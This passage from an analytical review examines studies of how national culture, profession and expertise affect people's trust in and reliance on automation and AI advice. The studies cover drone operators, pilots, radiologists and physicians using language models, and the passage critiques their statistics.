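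The researchers removed two items because they performed so badly in some countries. Even without them, only three of the ten pairs of countries passed the second test on every score: Singapore with Brazil, Singapore with Estonia, and Malaysia with Mongolia. The trust score failed most often.

The five samples differed in age, however, which may account for some of the mismatch. About 70% of the Brazilians were aged 18 to 24, compared with 2 of the 109 Singaporeans. The test also had limited power, with little more than 100 people per country, so the three pairs that passed may still differ. Even so, researchers who rank countries on a trust scale need to show that its scores are comparable across countries. The gap of 1.8 points out of 7 between China and Finland is probably too wide to be an artefact, but a gap as small as the 0.3 points between Korea and the United States could be one.

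### From countries to people

Even if all these problems were solved and people in countries with higher power distance did trust automation more on average, it would not follow that more deferential individuals trust it more. That inference is the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a relationship between groups also holds among the individuals in them.

Suppose three people in country A score 20, 30 and 40 on deference and 5, 4 and 3 on trust, respectively, while three people in country B score 60, 70 and 80 on deference and 7, 6 and 5 on trust. Country B averages higher on both deference (70 against 30) and trust (6 against 4), yet in each country the more deferential people trust less. An employer who used the national averages to look for over-trust among the most deferential staff would pick the wrong people in both countries.

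People within a country also differ greatly in their values. McSweeney's *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (2013) cites a recalculation of Hofstede's data by Gerhart and Fang (2005), who found that nationality explained about 2% to 4% of the differences in individuals' values. Hofstede's own figure was 4.2%.

Nationality makes little difference to any one person's score if it explains only 4.2% of the variation. Suppose one country's average is a standard deviation above the average of all countries and another's is a standard deviation below it. If scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the higher country will outscore a random person from the lower one about 62% of the time, compared with 50% if nationality made no difference. The true share of variation explained by nationality may be somewhat larger, because random error in people's answers inflates the differences within countries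 but mostly cancels out in national averages, but nationality would still be a poor guide to how much any one overseer trusts automation.

The solution is to measure each person's values directly. In their 2016 survey, Chien and colleagues examined cultural characteristics and personality traits alongside trust. They report that individual differences significantly affected trust in each of the American, Taiwanese and Turkish samples.

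### Pilots grouped by cultural identity

Chan and Harris asked 106 pilots about their backgrounds and grouped them by their answers rather than by nationality. The pilots all worked for one international airline based in Hong Kong, which held the employer constant. There were 47 Westerners, 21 Asians and 38 "third culture kids", who had spent a significant part of childhood outside their parents' culture, had parents from different cultures or had attended an international school.

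Asian pilots liked automation most, averaging 3.29 out of 5, followed by the third culture group at 3.13 and Westerners at 2.82. This matches the older surveys. However, the statistical test seems to have counted each pilot's four answers as separate observations, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

The link with power distance is less clear. On Hofstede's formula, the Asian pilots had the lowest score (26.3) and the Westerners the highest (62.6), the reverse of what earlier research would predict. But the Asian pilots were the most tolerant of autocratic captains on the Command scale, which Helmreich and colleagues had used to measure power distance. So whether the pilots who liked automation most had high or low power distance depends on the questionnaire. Chan and Harris suggest that many of the Asian pilots had trained together at the airline and saw their colleagues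 as schoolmates, which could have lowered their scores on Hofstede's measure.

Individualism does not explain the results either. The third culture group scored about the same on individualism as the Westerners (66.3 and 66.6), but its liking for automation was closer to that of the Asian pilots.

Previous employment may matter more than national culture. About 94% of the Western pilots had flown for another airline, compared with 47% of the third culture group and 14% of the Asian pilots, so the groups with less experience elsewhere liked automation more. The groups fell in the same order when pilots rated whether their company expected them always to use automation. The Asian pilots averaged 4.30, the third culture group 3.53 and the Westerners 3.28, although all worked for the same company. Pilots who had known only this airline may have absorbed its policy more fully, or Asian pilots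 may have read the same policy as stricter. With only 106 volunteers from a workforce of 3,275, the study could not easily separate these explanations.

The three groups of pilots differed in how much they liked automation but gave similar answers about relying on it. On those questions, the Western group averaged 3.28, the third culture group 3.33 and the Asian group 3.25.

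## Whether national differences in trust change behaviour

The Hong Kong pilots' similar answers about relying on automation were only self-reports. To test whether nationality affects what overseers do, researchers have to give people in several countries the same imperfect system and count how often they check it, follow it and catch its errors. Chien and colleagues did this in an experiment published in 2018, with 120 students from one university in each of the United States, Taiwan and Turkey.

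### A target finder that was sometimes wrong

Each student supervised five simulated drones in two ten-minute sessions. Whenever a drone reached its destination, the student saw a low-resolution picture and had to decide whether it contained an assigned target. The student clicked "Hit" to attack the target or "Safe" to call off the attack, and learned at once whether the decision was correct. Meanwhile the other drones kept moving, and the student had to steer them away from each other and from hazard areas.

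A target finder gave advice on every picture by showing a coloured frame. Red meant a target was very likely, yellow meant the finder was less certain, and green meant there was probably no target. With red and yellow frames, the finder also drew a box around the suspected target. Half the students had a finder that was right 80% of the time whatever the colour. For the other half, red and green frames were still right 80% of the time but yellow ones only 20%, which made the finder right 60% of the time overall. The researchers told all the students that the finder was fairly but not perfectly reliable. They varied the task load by making the drones fly twice as fast in one of the two sessions.

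Before deciding, a student could click "Check" to get a sharper picture after three seconds, but the drones kept flying during the delay. Checking is therefore a direct measure of monitoring, and one would expect people who distrust the finder to check more often despite the delay.

### The least trusting group checked least

| | United States | Taiwan | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in automation before use (out of 5) | 3.69 | 3.48 | 3.26 |
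| Checks per decision | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Share of decisions correct, 80% finder | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Share of decisions correct, 60% finder | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Over-reliance after the finder's first failure | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.45 |

The Turkish students trusted automation least, yet they checked least and over-relied most, meaning they made the most wrong decisions by going along with the finder. The American and Taiwanese students did not differ significantly in how much they checked. The gap between them and the Turkish students was widest with yellow frames, where the finder's results were least certain and checking was most useful.

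The three groups agreed with the finder's red and yellow frames about equally often, but the Turkish students accepted more false alarms than the Americans and rejected more real targets than either other group. In a made-up example, a finder raises 100 alarms, of which 80 are right. One overseer accepts 72 of the right alarms and 4 of the wrong ones, and another accepts 62 of the right alarms and 14 of the wrong ones. Both agree with the finder 76 times, but the first makes 88 correct decisions and the second makes 68. An employer who counted only how often staff overrule a system would rate the two equally.

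Oversight added little when the finder was good. A student who always followed the 80% finder would have been right 80% of the time. The Americans beat that by four points and the Taiwanese by one, while the Turkish students fell two points short. With the 60% finder, all three groups did at least 15 points better than they would have by always following it.

The Turkish students distrusted the system, yet checked it less. Chien and colleagues suggest that they depended less on the finder's warnings and more on their own abilities. People who trust their own eyes may see no need for a sharper picture. This explains the low checking, but fits poorly with how often the same students accepted false alarms.

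The Turkish students had the lowest average trust score, but they scored far below the Americans on only one of the questionnaire's three parts, which asked whether decision aids provide good and sufficient information (3.07 against 4.02). They expected aids to improve their results almost as much as the Americans did (3.53 against 3.58).

Practice with computers may explain the differences in checking better than trust does. The Taiwanese students typically used a computer for about 30 hours a week, the Americans for 25 and the Turkish students for 18, and the groups that used computers more also checked more. A student who is slower with the controls has less time to spare for a three-second delay. With only three groups, the match could easily be a coincidence, but computer practice fits the results as well as any cultural explanation does.

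The over-reliance figures need more caution than the rest because they imply that the finder was wrong more often than its error rate of 20% or 40%. In the decisions counted after the first failure, Americans followed the finder 56% of the time, wrongly in 33% of decisions and rightly in 23%. They were right in 53% of decisions, so the remaining 30% must have been correct refusals. That means the finder was wrong in 63% of these decisions (33% plus 30%). The same calculation gives 58% for Taiwan and 67% for Turkey. Perhaps the count includes some of the failures themselves. The checking and accuracy figures cover whole sessions and are firmer evidence.

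### How large the national differences were

A difference between countries can be statistically significant and still too small to matter. Chien and colleagues report many of their effects as eta squared (η²), which is the share of variation in an outcome that goes with one factor, after setting aside the variation that goes with the others:

η² = *V*(factor) / [*V*(factor) + *V*(unexplained)].

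An η² of 0 means that the group averages are identical, and 1 means that everybody within a group scores the same but the groups differ. Where a paper gives only the test statistic *F*, with *d*₁ and *d*₂ degrees of freedom, η² is *d*₁*F* / (*d*₁*F* + *d*₂). For the effect of country on checking, *F* was 7.855 with 2 and 672 degrees of freedom, so η² is 15.71 / 687.71, or about 0.023. The checking row below uses this calculated value, and the other rows use published values.

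| Outcome | Country | Finder's reliability | Task load |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks per decision | 0.023 | under 0.001 | 0.003 |
| Share of decisions correct | 0.060 | 0.021 | 0.009 |
| Agreement with red and yellow frames | 0.003 | 0.772 | 0.019 |
| Agreement with green frames | 0.013 | 0.015 | 0.420 |

Country explains little of the variation in any outcome. Taiwanese and Turkish students differed most in their checking rates, but if those rates follow a bell curve, a random session by a Taiwanese student would show more checking than a random session by a Turkish student only about 60% of the time.

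Reliability and task load had far larger effects on agreement than country did, but the largest figure in the table, 0.772 for reliability, is partly built into the experiment. If red and yellow frames are equally common, a perfect overseer who accepts every correct alarm and rejects every false one would agree with 80% of the better finder's alarms and 50% of the worse finder's. Her agreement would drop sharply although her judgement had not changed. The figure therefore does not mean that reliability affects people's willingness to rely on the finder 250 times more strongly than country does.

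When faster drones raised the task load, students went along with red and yellow frames slightly more often, as people tend to do when they need the automation's help to keep up, but they went along with green frames much less often.

Checking and accuracy are better measures of oversight than agreement, and country mattered more for both than reliability or load did. Doubling the finder's error rate had no detectable overall effect on how often students checked it. This should worry an employer more than the national gap, because it means students of all three nationalities were poor at directing their checks to the less reliable system.

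The 672 degrees of freedom also suggest that the analysis treated each student's two sessions as coming from different people, which overstates the certainty of the results. Even if every student had behaved identically in both sessions, the national difference in checking would probably still be statistically significant (*p* would be about 0.02), but some of the weaker findings would not.

National differences in trust seem to have shrunk with use, as Hoff and Bashir's layers would suggest. Country explained about 8% of the variation in trust before the experiment, then about 5% of the variation in trust in the target finder after the slower session and 2% after the faster one. The students answered different questions before and after, so the comparison is rough.

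### Predictions about honour and face cultures

Before the experiment, Chien and colleagues recorded ten hypotheses, most of them from the theory of dignity, honour and face cultures. In their abstract they describe the results as consistent with these hypotheses, but in their discussion they reject two and find no support for a third. The results did fit the prediction about initial trust. It was highest among Americans, in whose culture people supposedly give trust until someone abuses it, and lowest among Turkish students, in whose culture people supposedly have to earn it.

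The predictions about behaviour were less accurate. The researchers expected Turkish students to monitor more than Americans because people who fear betrayal should watch closely, but the Turkish students monitored less. The researchers also expected Turkish students to abandon the finder after a failure or return to it slowly. These students complied with it about as often as the Taiwanese did. The researchers count a hypothesis about employers encouraging staff to use the automation as partly supported, although they never varied that encouragement.

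The results only weakly support the most important prediction for oversight, that operators from face cultures would keep relying on unreliable automation because high power distance might lead them to see it as an authority. Chien and colleagues consider it partly confirmed because, after the first failure, the Taiwanese participants followed the finder's advice 65% of the time, compared with 62% for the Turkish participants and 56% for the Americans. But these differences were not statistically significant (*p* = 0.082), and following advice is a fault only when the advice is wrong. The Taiwanese over-relied no more than the Americans did. If they had kept relying on a bad finder, their accuracy should have fallen the most, but it was two points lower with the worse finder, compared with four points lower for the Americans.

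One result does go in the predicted direction. Taiwanese students checked the worse finder less than the better one (0.47 versus 0.55 checks per decision), while the other two groups checked the worse one slightly more. This result is among those that would probably not survive a correction for counting students twice.

Another problem with the power distance explanation is that it fits only some of the results. On the Hofstede scores that the researchers used, Turkey has the highest power distance (66), followed by Taiwan (58) and the United States (40). If power distance made people defer to the finder, the Turkish students should have deferred the most, and the Taiwanese more than the Americans. The Turkish students' low checking and high over-reliance fit this prediction, but the Taiwanese did not check less than the Americans.

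### When the reason for the advice is hidden

*Influence of culture, transparency, trust, and degree of automation on automation use* (Chien, Lewis and colleagues, 2020) covers the same students' other task, keeping the drones apart. One group got no help. A second saw a highlight on the map wherever two drones were about to come too close, and had to change the route by hand. A third had a planner that worked out a safe route and offered it through a button marked "AUTO", but showed neither the danger nor the new route before the student accepted. The fourth had both the highlight and the planner. About 30 students from each country used each version.

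Acceptance of the planner's routes ranged from 22% among Turkish students with the planner alone to 79% among Taiwanese students who also had a highlight showing the reason for the advice. With the planner alone, the Taiwanese accepted 11.25 routes on average, about twice as many as the Americans and Turkish students (5.47). Adding the highlight raised the American and Turkish average to 13.18 and the Taiwanese average to 14.67, and the national difference in acceptance was no longer significant. The highlight had a larger effect than country, with η² values of 0.08 and 0.03 converted from the published test statistics.

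The experiment cannot show which students would have followed a dangerous route, because the planner's routes were always safe. Only 10% of the alerts that triggered the routes were false, so accepting every route would have prevented all collisions between drones and caused only a few needless detours. The Taiwanese students came closest to this strategy, while the American and Turkish students turned down help that they would have done well to accept. It is therefore hard to defend Chien, Lewis and colleagues' interpretation that the Taiwanese students' acceptance of unexplained routes was automation bias and confirmed that people in face cultures defer to an authoritative source.

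In the study, students who trusted the system more accepted more of its routes when they had the planner alone (a correlation of 0.30). When the highlight let them see the danger for themselves, the correlation fell to 0.09, indistinguishable from zero. So a national difference in trust should matter most where overseers cannot see why a system recommends something.

Within countries, the correlation between trust and reliance for the planner alone was 0.44 among Turkish students, 0.27 among Americans and 0.17 among Taiwanese. Each figure is based on about 30 students, and a gap as large as the one between Turkey and Taiwan would often arise by chance, so these figures are not good evidence that trust guides reliance in Turkey but not in Taiwan.

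Together, the two halves of the experiment count against any general national tendency to rely on machines. The Turkish students refused most of a sound planner's routes but, in the same sessions, accepted more of the target finder's false alarms than the Americans did. The Taiwanese students accepted unexplained routes most readily but also checked the target finder most often. The researchers recommend extra training to raise trust in honour cultures, and suggest it may be unwise to introduce cars without steering wheels there. Raising the Turkish students' trust might have helped them with the planner, but it may not have helped them reject the finder's false alarms. A study of 120 students from one university is also a weak basis for advice about cars across the Middle East, the Mediterranean and Latin America.

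It is also uncertain whether culture caused these differences. The researchers acknowledge that they compared whole groups and could not rule out other differences between the students. For example, the Americans studied information science, while the Taiwanese and Turkish students studied business. Nawangsari (2021), in *Trust in Automated Cars within Eastern and Western Societies*, tried to isolate culture by measuring each participant's individualism and collectivism. She showed 123 people in Indonesia and the Netherlands positive and negative videos of automated cars, and measured their trust in the cars but not their reliance on them. The Indonesians trusted the cars more, but she concluded that their cultural orientations were unlikely to be the reason.

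### Advice about enemy aircraft in nine countries

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports a survey experiment with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries: Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States. The samples represented the adult population rather than just students, except in China and Russia, where they represented adults in cities.

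Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's, using features such as the shape of the wings and tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with seven or ten seconds for each picture and some features partly or wholly hidden. They gave an answer, then received advice and could change their mind. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it was correct, and whether the adviser had undergone extensive testing and training or was still going through it. In some rounds, participants received no advice and their first answer stood.

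People who knew a moderate amount about AI were the most likely to change their answer after advice from the AI. Horowitz and Kahn combined knowledge, familiarity and experience into one index. With other characteristics held constant, the chance of switching was 20% for people at the bottom of the index, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. For familiarity alone, the figures were 19%, 29% and 22%. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate how much they understand. People who had done well in practice also switched less. Those with a perfect practice score switched 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those with no correct answers.

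Only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly, so the results for the highest level of AI knowledge are based on few people. A person who switches answers may also be moving from a wrong answer to a right one, so switching doesn't by itself show automation bias. Participants averaged only 2.65 correct answers out of 5 in practice, barely better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. It is sensible for someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart to take advice from an extensively tested system.

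The researchers used country only as a control variable and did not report switching rates by country. In the rounds with AI advice, a statistical model that included country, age, sex, education, practice score, task difficulty and the adviser's described training explained 1.5% of the variation in switching, so country alone cannot have explained more than that.

A limit of 1.5% rules out a dominant effect of nationality but still leaves room for a moderate one that an employer might notice, because single yes-or-no decisions are so variable that no model explains much of the variation. With an average switching rate of about 23%, national rates could have a standard deviation of about five percentage points. Some countries could then be near 18% and others near 28%, a gap as wide as the one between people with the least familiarity with AI and those in the middle.

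*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses part of the same data for a stricter measure of over-reliance. It compares the 702 participants who were 25 or younger and had attended university with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, who did the same task in 2025. The analysis covers only the easier rounds, where participants could check the AI's advice against the picture. The younger public followed wrong advice in 9.0% of these rounds and rejected correct advice in 45.1%. Cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% and rejected correct advice about as often as the younger public did.

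The researchers attribute the cadets' advantage to military education and experience with AI, but the comparison does not separate profession from nationality. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries, and the analysis adjusted for age, sex, attitudes, AI background and practice scores but not country. Comparing the cadets only with young Americans would have reduced this problem, but it would have left few people to compare. The public sample also did the task three years before the cadets, when fewer people had used AI tools.

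### No superior and little to lose

In all these experiments, the participant made the final decision alone, with no superior to contradict. They therefore provide no evidence on whether a junior overseer in Taipei or Istanbul is slower to challenge a manager than one in Pittsburgh. National differences could be larger in how readily overseers challenge a manager than in how they notice and judge a fault.

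The students' mistakes also harmed nobody, because the drones and aircraft were pictures and the penalty for an error was a few points of simulated damage. Real danger might lead people to check more, which could narrow the gap between groups, or widen it if some groups respond more strongly than others. In an organisation that punishes delay, real danger might also make people more reluctant to spend three seconds checking.

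The students in the drone experiment also learned after every decision whether they had been right, which few working overseers do. The officers of the Royal Majesty, for example, followed a wrong position for more than a day before they learned of the error. Prompt feedback lets people replace their initial expectations with experience, so the experiment may understate how long a national difference in initial trust would last on the job.

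## Profession, expertise and employer

The West Point cadets who resisted wrong advice better than young civilians shared a profession, had more relevant training and served one institution. Any of these could explain why they did better. The claim that pilots trust automation is similarly ambiguous. It may be about professional culture, meaning the beliefs, habits and self-image that pilots share across airlines and countries. It may be about expertise, since a pilot with 10,000 flying hours has seen more autopilot errors than a student has. Or it may be about organisational culture, meaning the norms, rules, training and incentives of one airline.

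A single survey answer can mix the effects of profession, expertise and employer. In a survey for *Rethinking Pilot Attitudes toward Automation*, an undated draft from the cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins's research group, American airline pilots rated the statement "I use the automation mainly because my company wants me to." A pilot may disagree because he is proud of making his own decisions, as pilots generally are, or because he knows from experience when the automation helps. He may also disagree because his airline has dropped an old policy of using whatever equipment it had bought and now leaves the choice to him, as several airlines had recently done.

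### A shared belief in invulnerability

Pilots share a common culture, but it mostly concerns how they see their own work and abilities. Helmreich and colleagues found that more than 15,000 pilots in over 20 countries described these in much the same way. Many claimed that fatigue did not affect them, that they made decisions as well in an emergency as at any other time, and that a true professional leaves personal problems outside the cockpit. One pilot told a training seminar that "Checklists are for the lame and weak." Pilots also liked their work, with average agreement with "I like my job" at least 4.5 out of 5 in each of 19 countries.

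The researchers trace this self-image to the early days of flying, when the work was so dangerous that only people who felt invulnerable would take it up. They found equally unrealistic attitudes among physicians and ships' officers. The group began studying medicine after physicians in Basel asked it to adapt its methods to the operating room, according to its university, UT Austin.

An overseer who believes that tiredness does not affect his performance has little reason to use a checklist or welcome a colleague's cross-check, so he may miss more faults. He may also be slower to hand his work to a machine. The survey answers cannot show which effect is larger because they do not record the faults each pilot missed.

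Trust in automation does not seem to be part of this common outlook, since pilots' opinions of automation varied widely from country to country.

### Ten years of unchanged answers

Hutchins's group doubted that surveys of pilots' attitudes to automation measure what happens in the cockpit. The psychologist Earl Wiener had published a well-known one in 1989. About ten years later, the group put 15 of his statements to Boeing 757 and 767 pilots at a major American airline and received 562 usable replies. These pilots worked for a different airline, flew different planes and had more experience of automated aircraft than Wiener's. Yet the statements that had drawn a common view from Wiener's pilots, or split them into two camps, did the same with these pilots.

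The group also interviewed pilots at another American airline who were about to learn to fly the Airbus A320. Pilots who had flown automated aircraft and those who had not voiced the same concerns. They expected the aircraft to do everything, the pilot to sit and watch, and flying skills to fade as a result. The pilots with no experience of automation must have picked up these ideas from other people. The researchers concluded that survey answers mix personal experience with beliefs common in the profession, and that nobody can tell from the answers alone how much comes from each.

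To test this, they used the ideas from the interviews to predict which survey statements would split opinion. Pilots believe that unused skills decay, for example, but they are also proud of their skills, and many fly by hand to preserve them. The researchers therefore predicted a split over whether too much automation erodes flying skills, and the answers split slightly. They made predictions for ten of the 16 statements and got nine right.

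That score is less impressive than it looks. The researchers had already studied the survey answers and tried to explain them before making their predictions. Predicting a split every time would have scored six, because six of the ten statements split opinion. A simpler possible explanation for the stability over ten years is that cockpit automation kept causing the same difficulties.

The interviews are better evidence, but they do not show that the pilots' beliefs were false, since pilots may repeat a belief because it is true. Still, if newcomers and veterans give the same answers, those answers are a poor measure of what either group does, so the draft recommends observing pilots at work.

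Most of the trainee general practitioners interviewed in Germany for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* insisted that the physician remains responsible for the decision. One said of an AI system's answer, "I would never simply adopt it or rely on it." Three trainees, possibly including some of that majority, admitted that an AI answer had come close to swaying them strongly. Experiments are needed to determine whether physicians do adopt wrong answers.

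### Radiologists and false findings

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to sort 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) into the standard categories for how suspicious they looked. Each image came with a suggestion supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build the system's credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the results.

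A simple model helps to interpret the results. Suppose a radiologist adopts the suggestion without question in a share *f* of cases, and in the rest makes an independent judgement that is correct with probability *u*. Then

P(correct | right suggestion) = *f* + (1 − *f*)*u*, and

P(correct | wrong suggestion) = (1 − *f*)*u*.

Subtracting the second line from the first gives *f*. The last two columns of the table use this calculation, and the others give the published results.

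| Experience | Correct with right suggestion | Correct with wrong suggestion | Implied *f* | Implied *u* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% | 60% | 49% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 57% | 57% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% | 37% | 72% |

When the system's suggestions were right, the three groups were almost equally accurate, so an employer who tested them only on those cases would have seen no benefit from experience. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were more than twice as accurate as the least experienced. In this model, they followed the system less and judged better when they did not follow it. Either advantage alone would have raised the least experienced group's accuracy with wrong suggestions from 20% to only about 30%.

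The model treats the images with right and wrong suggestions as equally hard, which they may not have been. The experiment also used a simulated system that was wrong in 30% of the later cases, and a hospital would probably not keep a real system with that error rate. Even so, seniority was far from full protection, since the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images with wrong suggestions.

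In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms, bulges in the arteries of the brain, in 20 scans. Each radiologist read every scan both with and without a commercial AI system, at least four weeks apart, so comparing the two readings shows what the system's advice changed. In half the scans, the system had marked at least one harmless feature as an aneurysm.

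The three least experienced readers rated these harmless features as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without the system, but in only 7 with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI scan more often with the system, 21 times compared with 9. Three board-certified radiologists gave 18 normal ratings without the system and 14 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. Three specialists in neuroradiology gave 19 normal ratings with or without it.

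The beginners found 69% of the real aneurysms unaided and all of them with the same system's help. Taking the system away to protect beginners from false alarms would therefore have left them missing nearly a third of the aneurysms. Each group had three readers, so the differences between groups may be due as much to the individuals as to their experience.

### Physicians and language models

A language model gives advice in fluent prose and can supply reasons for it, which may make its errors harder to spot than an incorrect mark on a scan. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult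 recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants chose to look at the advice, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

Physicians with the flawed recommendations put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% in the other group. If the whole loss fell on the three flawed cases, accuracy there was about 29 percentage points lower. But the other group had correct advice on those cases, so the gap includes both physicians who followed an error, which is automation bias, and physicians who merely lacked the help of correct advice. The trial shows that 20 hours of training did not make physicians immune to automation bias, but it does not show whether the training helped, because every participant had taken it.

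Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) could separate these effects in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* because they recorded each physician's answer before showing any advice. Forty-six physicians from 21 countries, all working in dermatology, each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw a language model's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether each passage supported that answer, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

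In 48 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and the model was wrong. Physicians kept the right answer in 31 of these (65%). They were much more likely to keep it when they thought that no cited passage supported the model's answer (23 of 25 decisions) than when they thought that at least one did (8 of 23).

Chanda and colleagues argue that citations meant to encourage checking can end up replacing it. This is plausible, but the researchers did not vary the citations. Physicians who were already coming to accept the model's answer may have rated its sources more highly as a result, in which case the ratings would reflect persuasion rather than cause it. The numbers are also small, and most of these physicians had finished their specialist training, so the study provides little evidence about whether experience helps.

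Warnings may help physicians at any level of experience. Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested them in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 trained physicians and planted errors in three of six recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Half the physicians saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic-light rating averaged from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning than physicians without these cues. But the traffic light is also machine advice, so part of the gain may come from physicians following better advice from machines.

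### When experience leads experts to reject good advice

An expert who resists wrong advice may also resist right advice. Whether to give way in a disagreement depends on who is more likely to be right in that disagreement. For a yes-or-no diagnosis, suppose the expert is right with probability *h*, the machine is right with probability *m*, and their errors are independent. Then

P(expert right | they disagree) = *h*(1 − *m*) / [*h*(1 − *m*) + *m*(1 − *h*)].

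If an expert is right 80% of the time and a machine 90%, the expert is right in only 31% of their disagreements. An expert who is right 95% of the time is right in 68% of disagreements with the same machine. Unless experts can tell from the case itself who made the mistake, holding firm therefore helps only those who are more accurate than the machine.

*Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, by Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues (2025), shows how hard it is to establish that experts reject AI advice too often. Twenty-two endoscopists, four of them experts, judged videos of the gullet for early cancer with and without an AI system. The researchers report that experts were more likely than others to abandon a correct diagnosis when the AI was also correct, and they suggest aversion to algorithms as the reason. This finding rests on five decisions by experts. Because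 there were only two possible diagnoses, the AI had agreed with the expert's original answer in all five cases. The changes are therefore more likely to reflect inconsistency between viewings than aversion to the AI.

In the same study, when the AI was right and the examiner had been wrong, experts switched to the right diagnosis in 16 of 57 cases (28%) and non-experts in 70 of 183 (38%). When the AI was wrong and the examiner had been right, experts gave up the right diagnosis in 5 of 18 cases (28%) and non-experts in 15 of 52 (29%). The experts appear to have gained less from good advice and to have been no safer from bad advice. But there were only four experts, so one or two who were reluctant to change their diagnoses could account for this.

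Ear specialists also rejected advice more often. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, professors accepted the AI's diagnosis in 66% of the cases where it differed from their own, compared with 84% for senior residents and 80% for junior residents. The professors were right in 11 of the 26 cases where they rejected it. Some of the other 15 rejections may have been disuse, but the AI may also have been wrong in some of those cases, because there were more than two possible diagnoses. Accepting the AI's diagnosis in all 26 cases would have lost the professors 11 correct diagnoses and gained them at most 15. Junior residents rejected the AI's diagnosis less often, but they were right in only 8 of the 48 cases where they did, a figure calculated by subtraction from the totals.

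Inexperience can also lead people to trust automation both too much and too little. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* describes an experiment in which medical students and physicians diagnosed ear infections with help from a pretend AI system that was right 86% of the time. Medical students, followed by the least experienced physicians, were the most likely to accept its wrong diagnoses and also the most likely to reject its right ones. The most experienced physicians were the most accurate. People who cannot judge a case themselves have no way to judge the advice, so telling them to trust the system more or less would only replace one error with the other.

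Experience, then, protects an overseer when the case contains something an expert can check. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested physicians on cases that didn't. The 105 physicians, who averaged 13 years' experience, decided whether to give a new drug to each of 60 fictitious patients. An AI system had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as less sensitive. The labels were uninformative, because in both groups 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians could have discovered this, since they saw each patient's outcome immediately.

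The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the patients with the favourable label and 56% of the others. They rated its effectiveness at 69.5 for the first group and 51 for the second, on a scale where the correct answer was 50 for both. By leaving patients untreated, the average physician lost between six and seven recoveries among the 30 patients with the unfavourable label, and fewer than two among the other 30. The researchers had earlier found the same pattern in anonymous internet volunteers. The task included no symptoms or histories, so medical knowledge could hardly help. Knowing how to learn from outcomes might have helped, but apparently did not.

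Neither the physicians' general attitude to AI nor their opinion of this system significantly predicted how often they gave the drug. Stated trust was also a poor guide to behaviour in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, where a group made up mainly of nurses gave wrong recommendations lower trust ratings but still accepted half of them. The same paper contrasts this with a 2025 experiment by Küper and colleagues, in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice and heavily on themselves. The dermatologists classified images in their own specialty, while the nurses' group assessed short written cases from primary care, so the contrast is weak evidence that nurses defer to AI more than dermatologists do.

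### What the employer controls

Two radiologists in the aneurysm study said they would feel obliged for legal reasons to follow up a finding marked by the AI, even if they doubted it. Their problem was the trouble they expected if they overruled the AI and turned out to be wrong, not skill or trust. The employer has the most power to change that expectation.

Employers differ widely in how they treat a warning. Helmreich and colleagues asked pilots at two airlines whether management would act on their safety suggestions. At one airline 68% thought it would, compared with 19% at the other. Pilots at the second airline were also less likely to know where to send a safety query (57% against 85%). A pilot who expects a challenge to be ignored has less reason to make one, so failure to act on challenges, the last step of oversight, can also discourage people from raising them. This can happen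 even where crew members speak freely to each other in the cockpit.

The British Post Office, a public body, is an extreme case. Kahn and colleagues describe how its faulty accounting software, which was not AI, led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters (who run local branches) for embezzlement. Officials accepted that hundreds of sub-postmasters had stolen money, though a software fault was the more likely explanation. An investigator handling one case might reasonably have suspected the sub-postmaster, but the organisation could see how many cases there were.

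Kahn and colleagues treat this as automation bias. It could also have been self-protection, because an employer that has already prosecuted people based on its software's output has a motive to keep trusting it. The case does not show how often officials accept wrong output in ordinary work, or whether caseworkers with less at stake would have doubted the figures.

### Patriot and AEGIS

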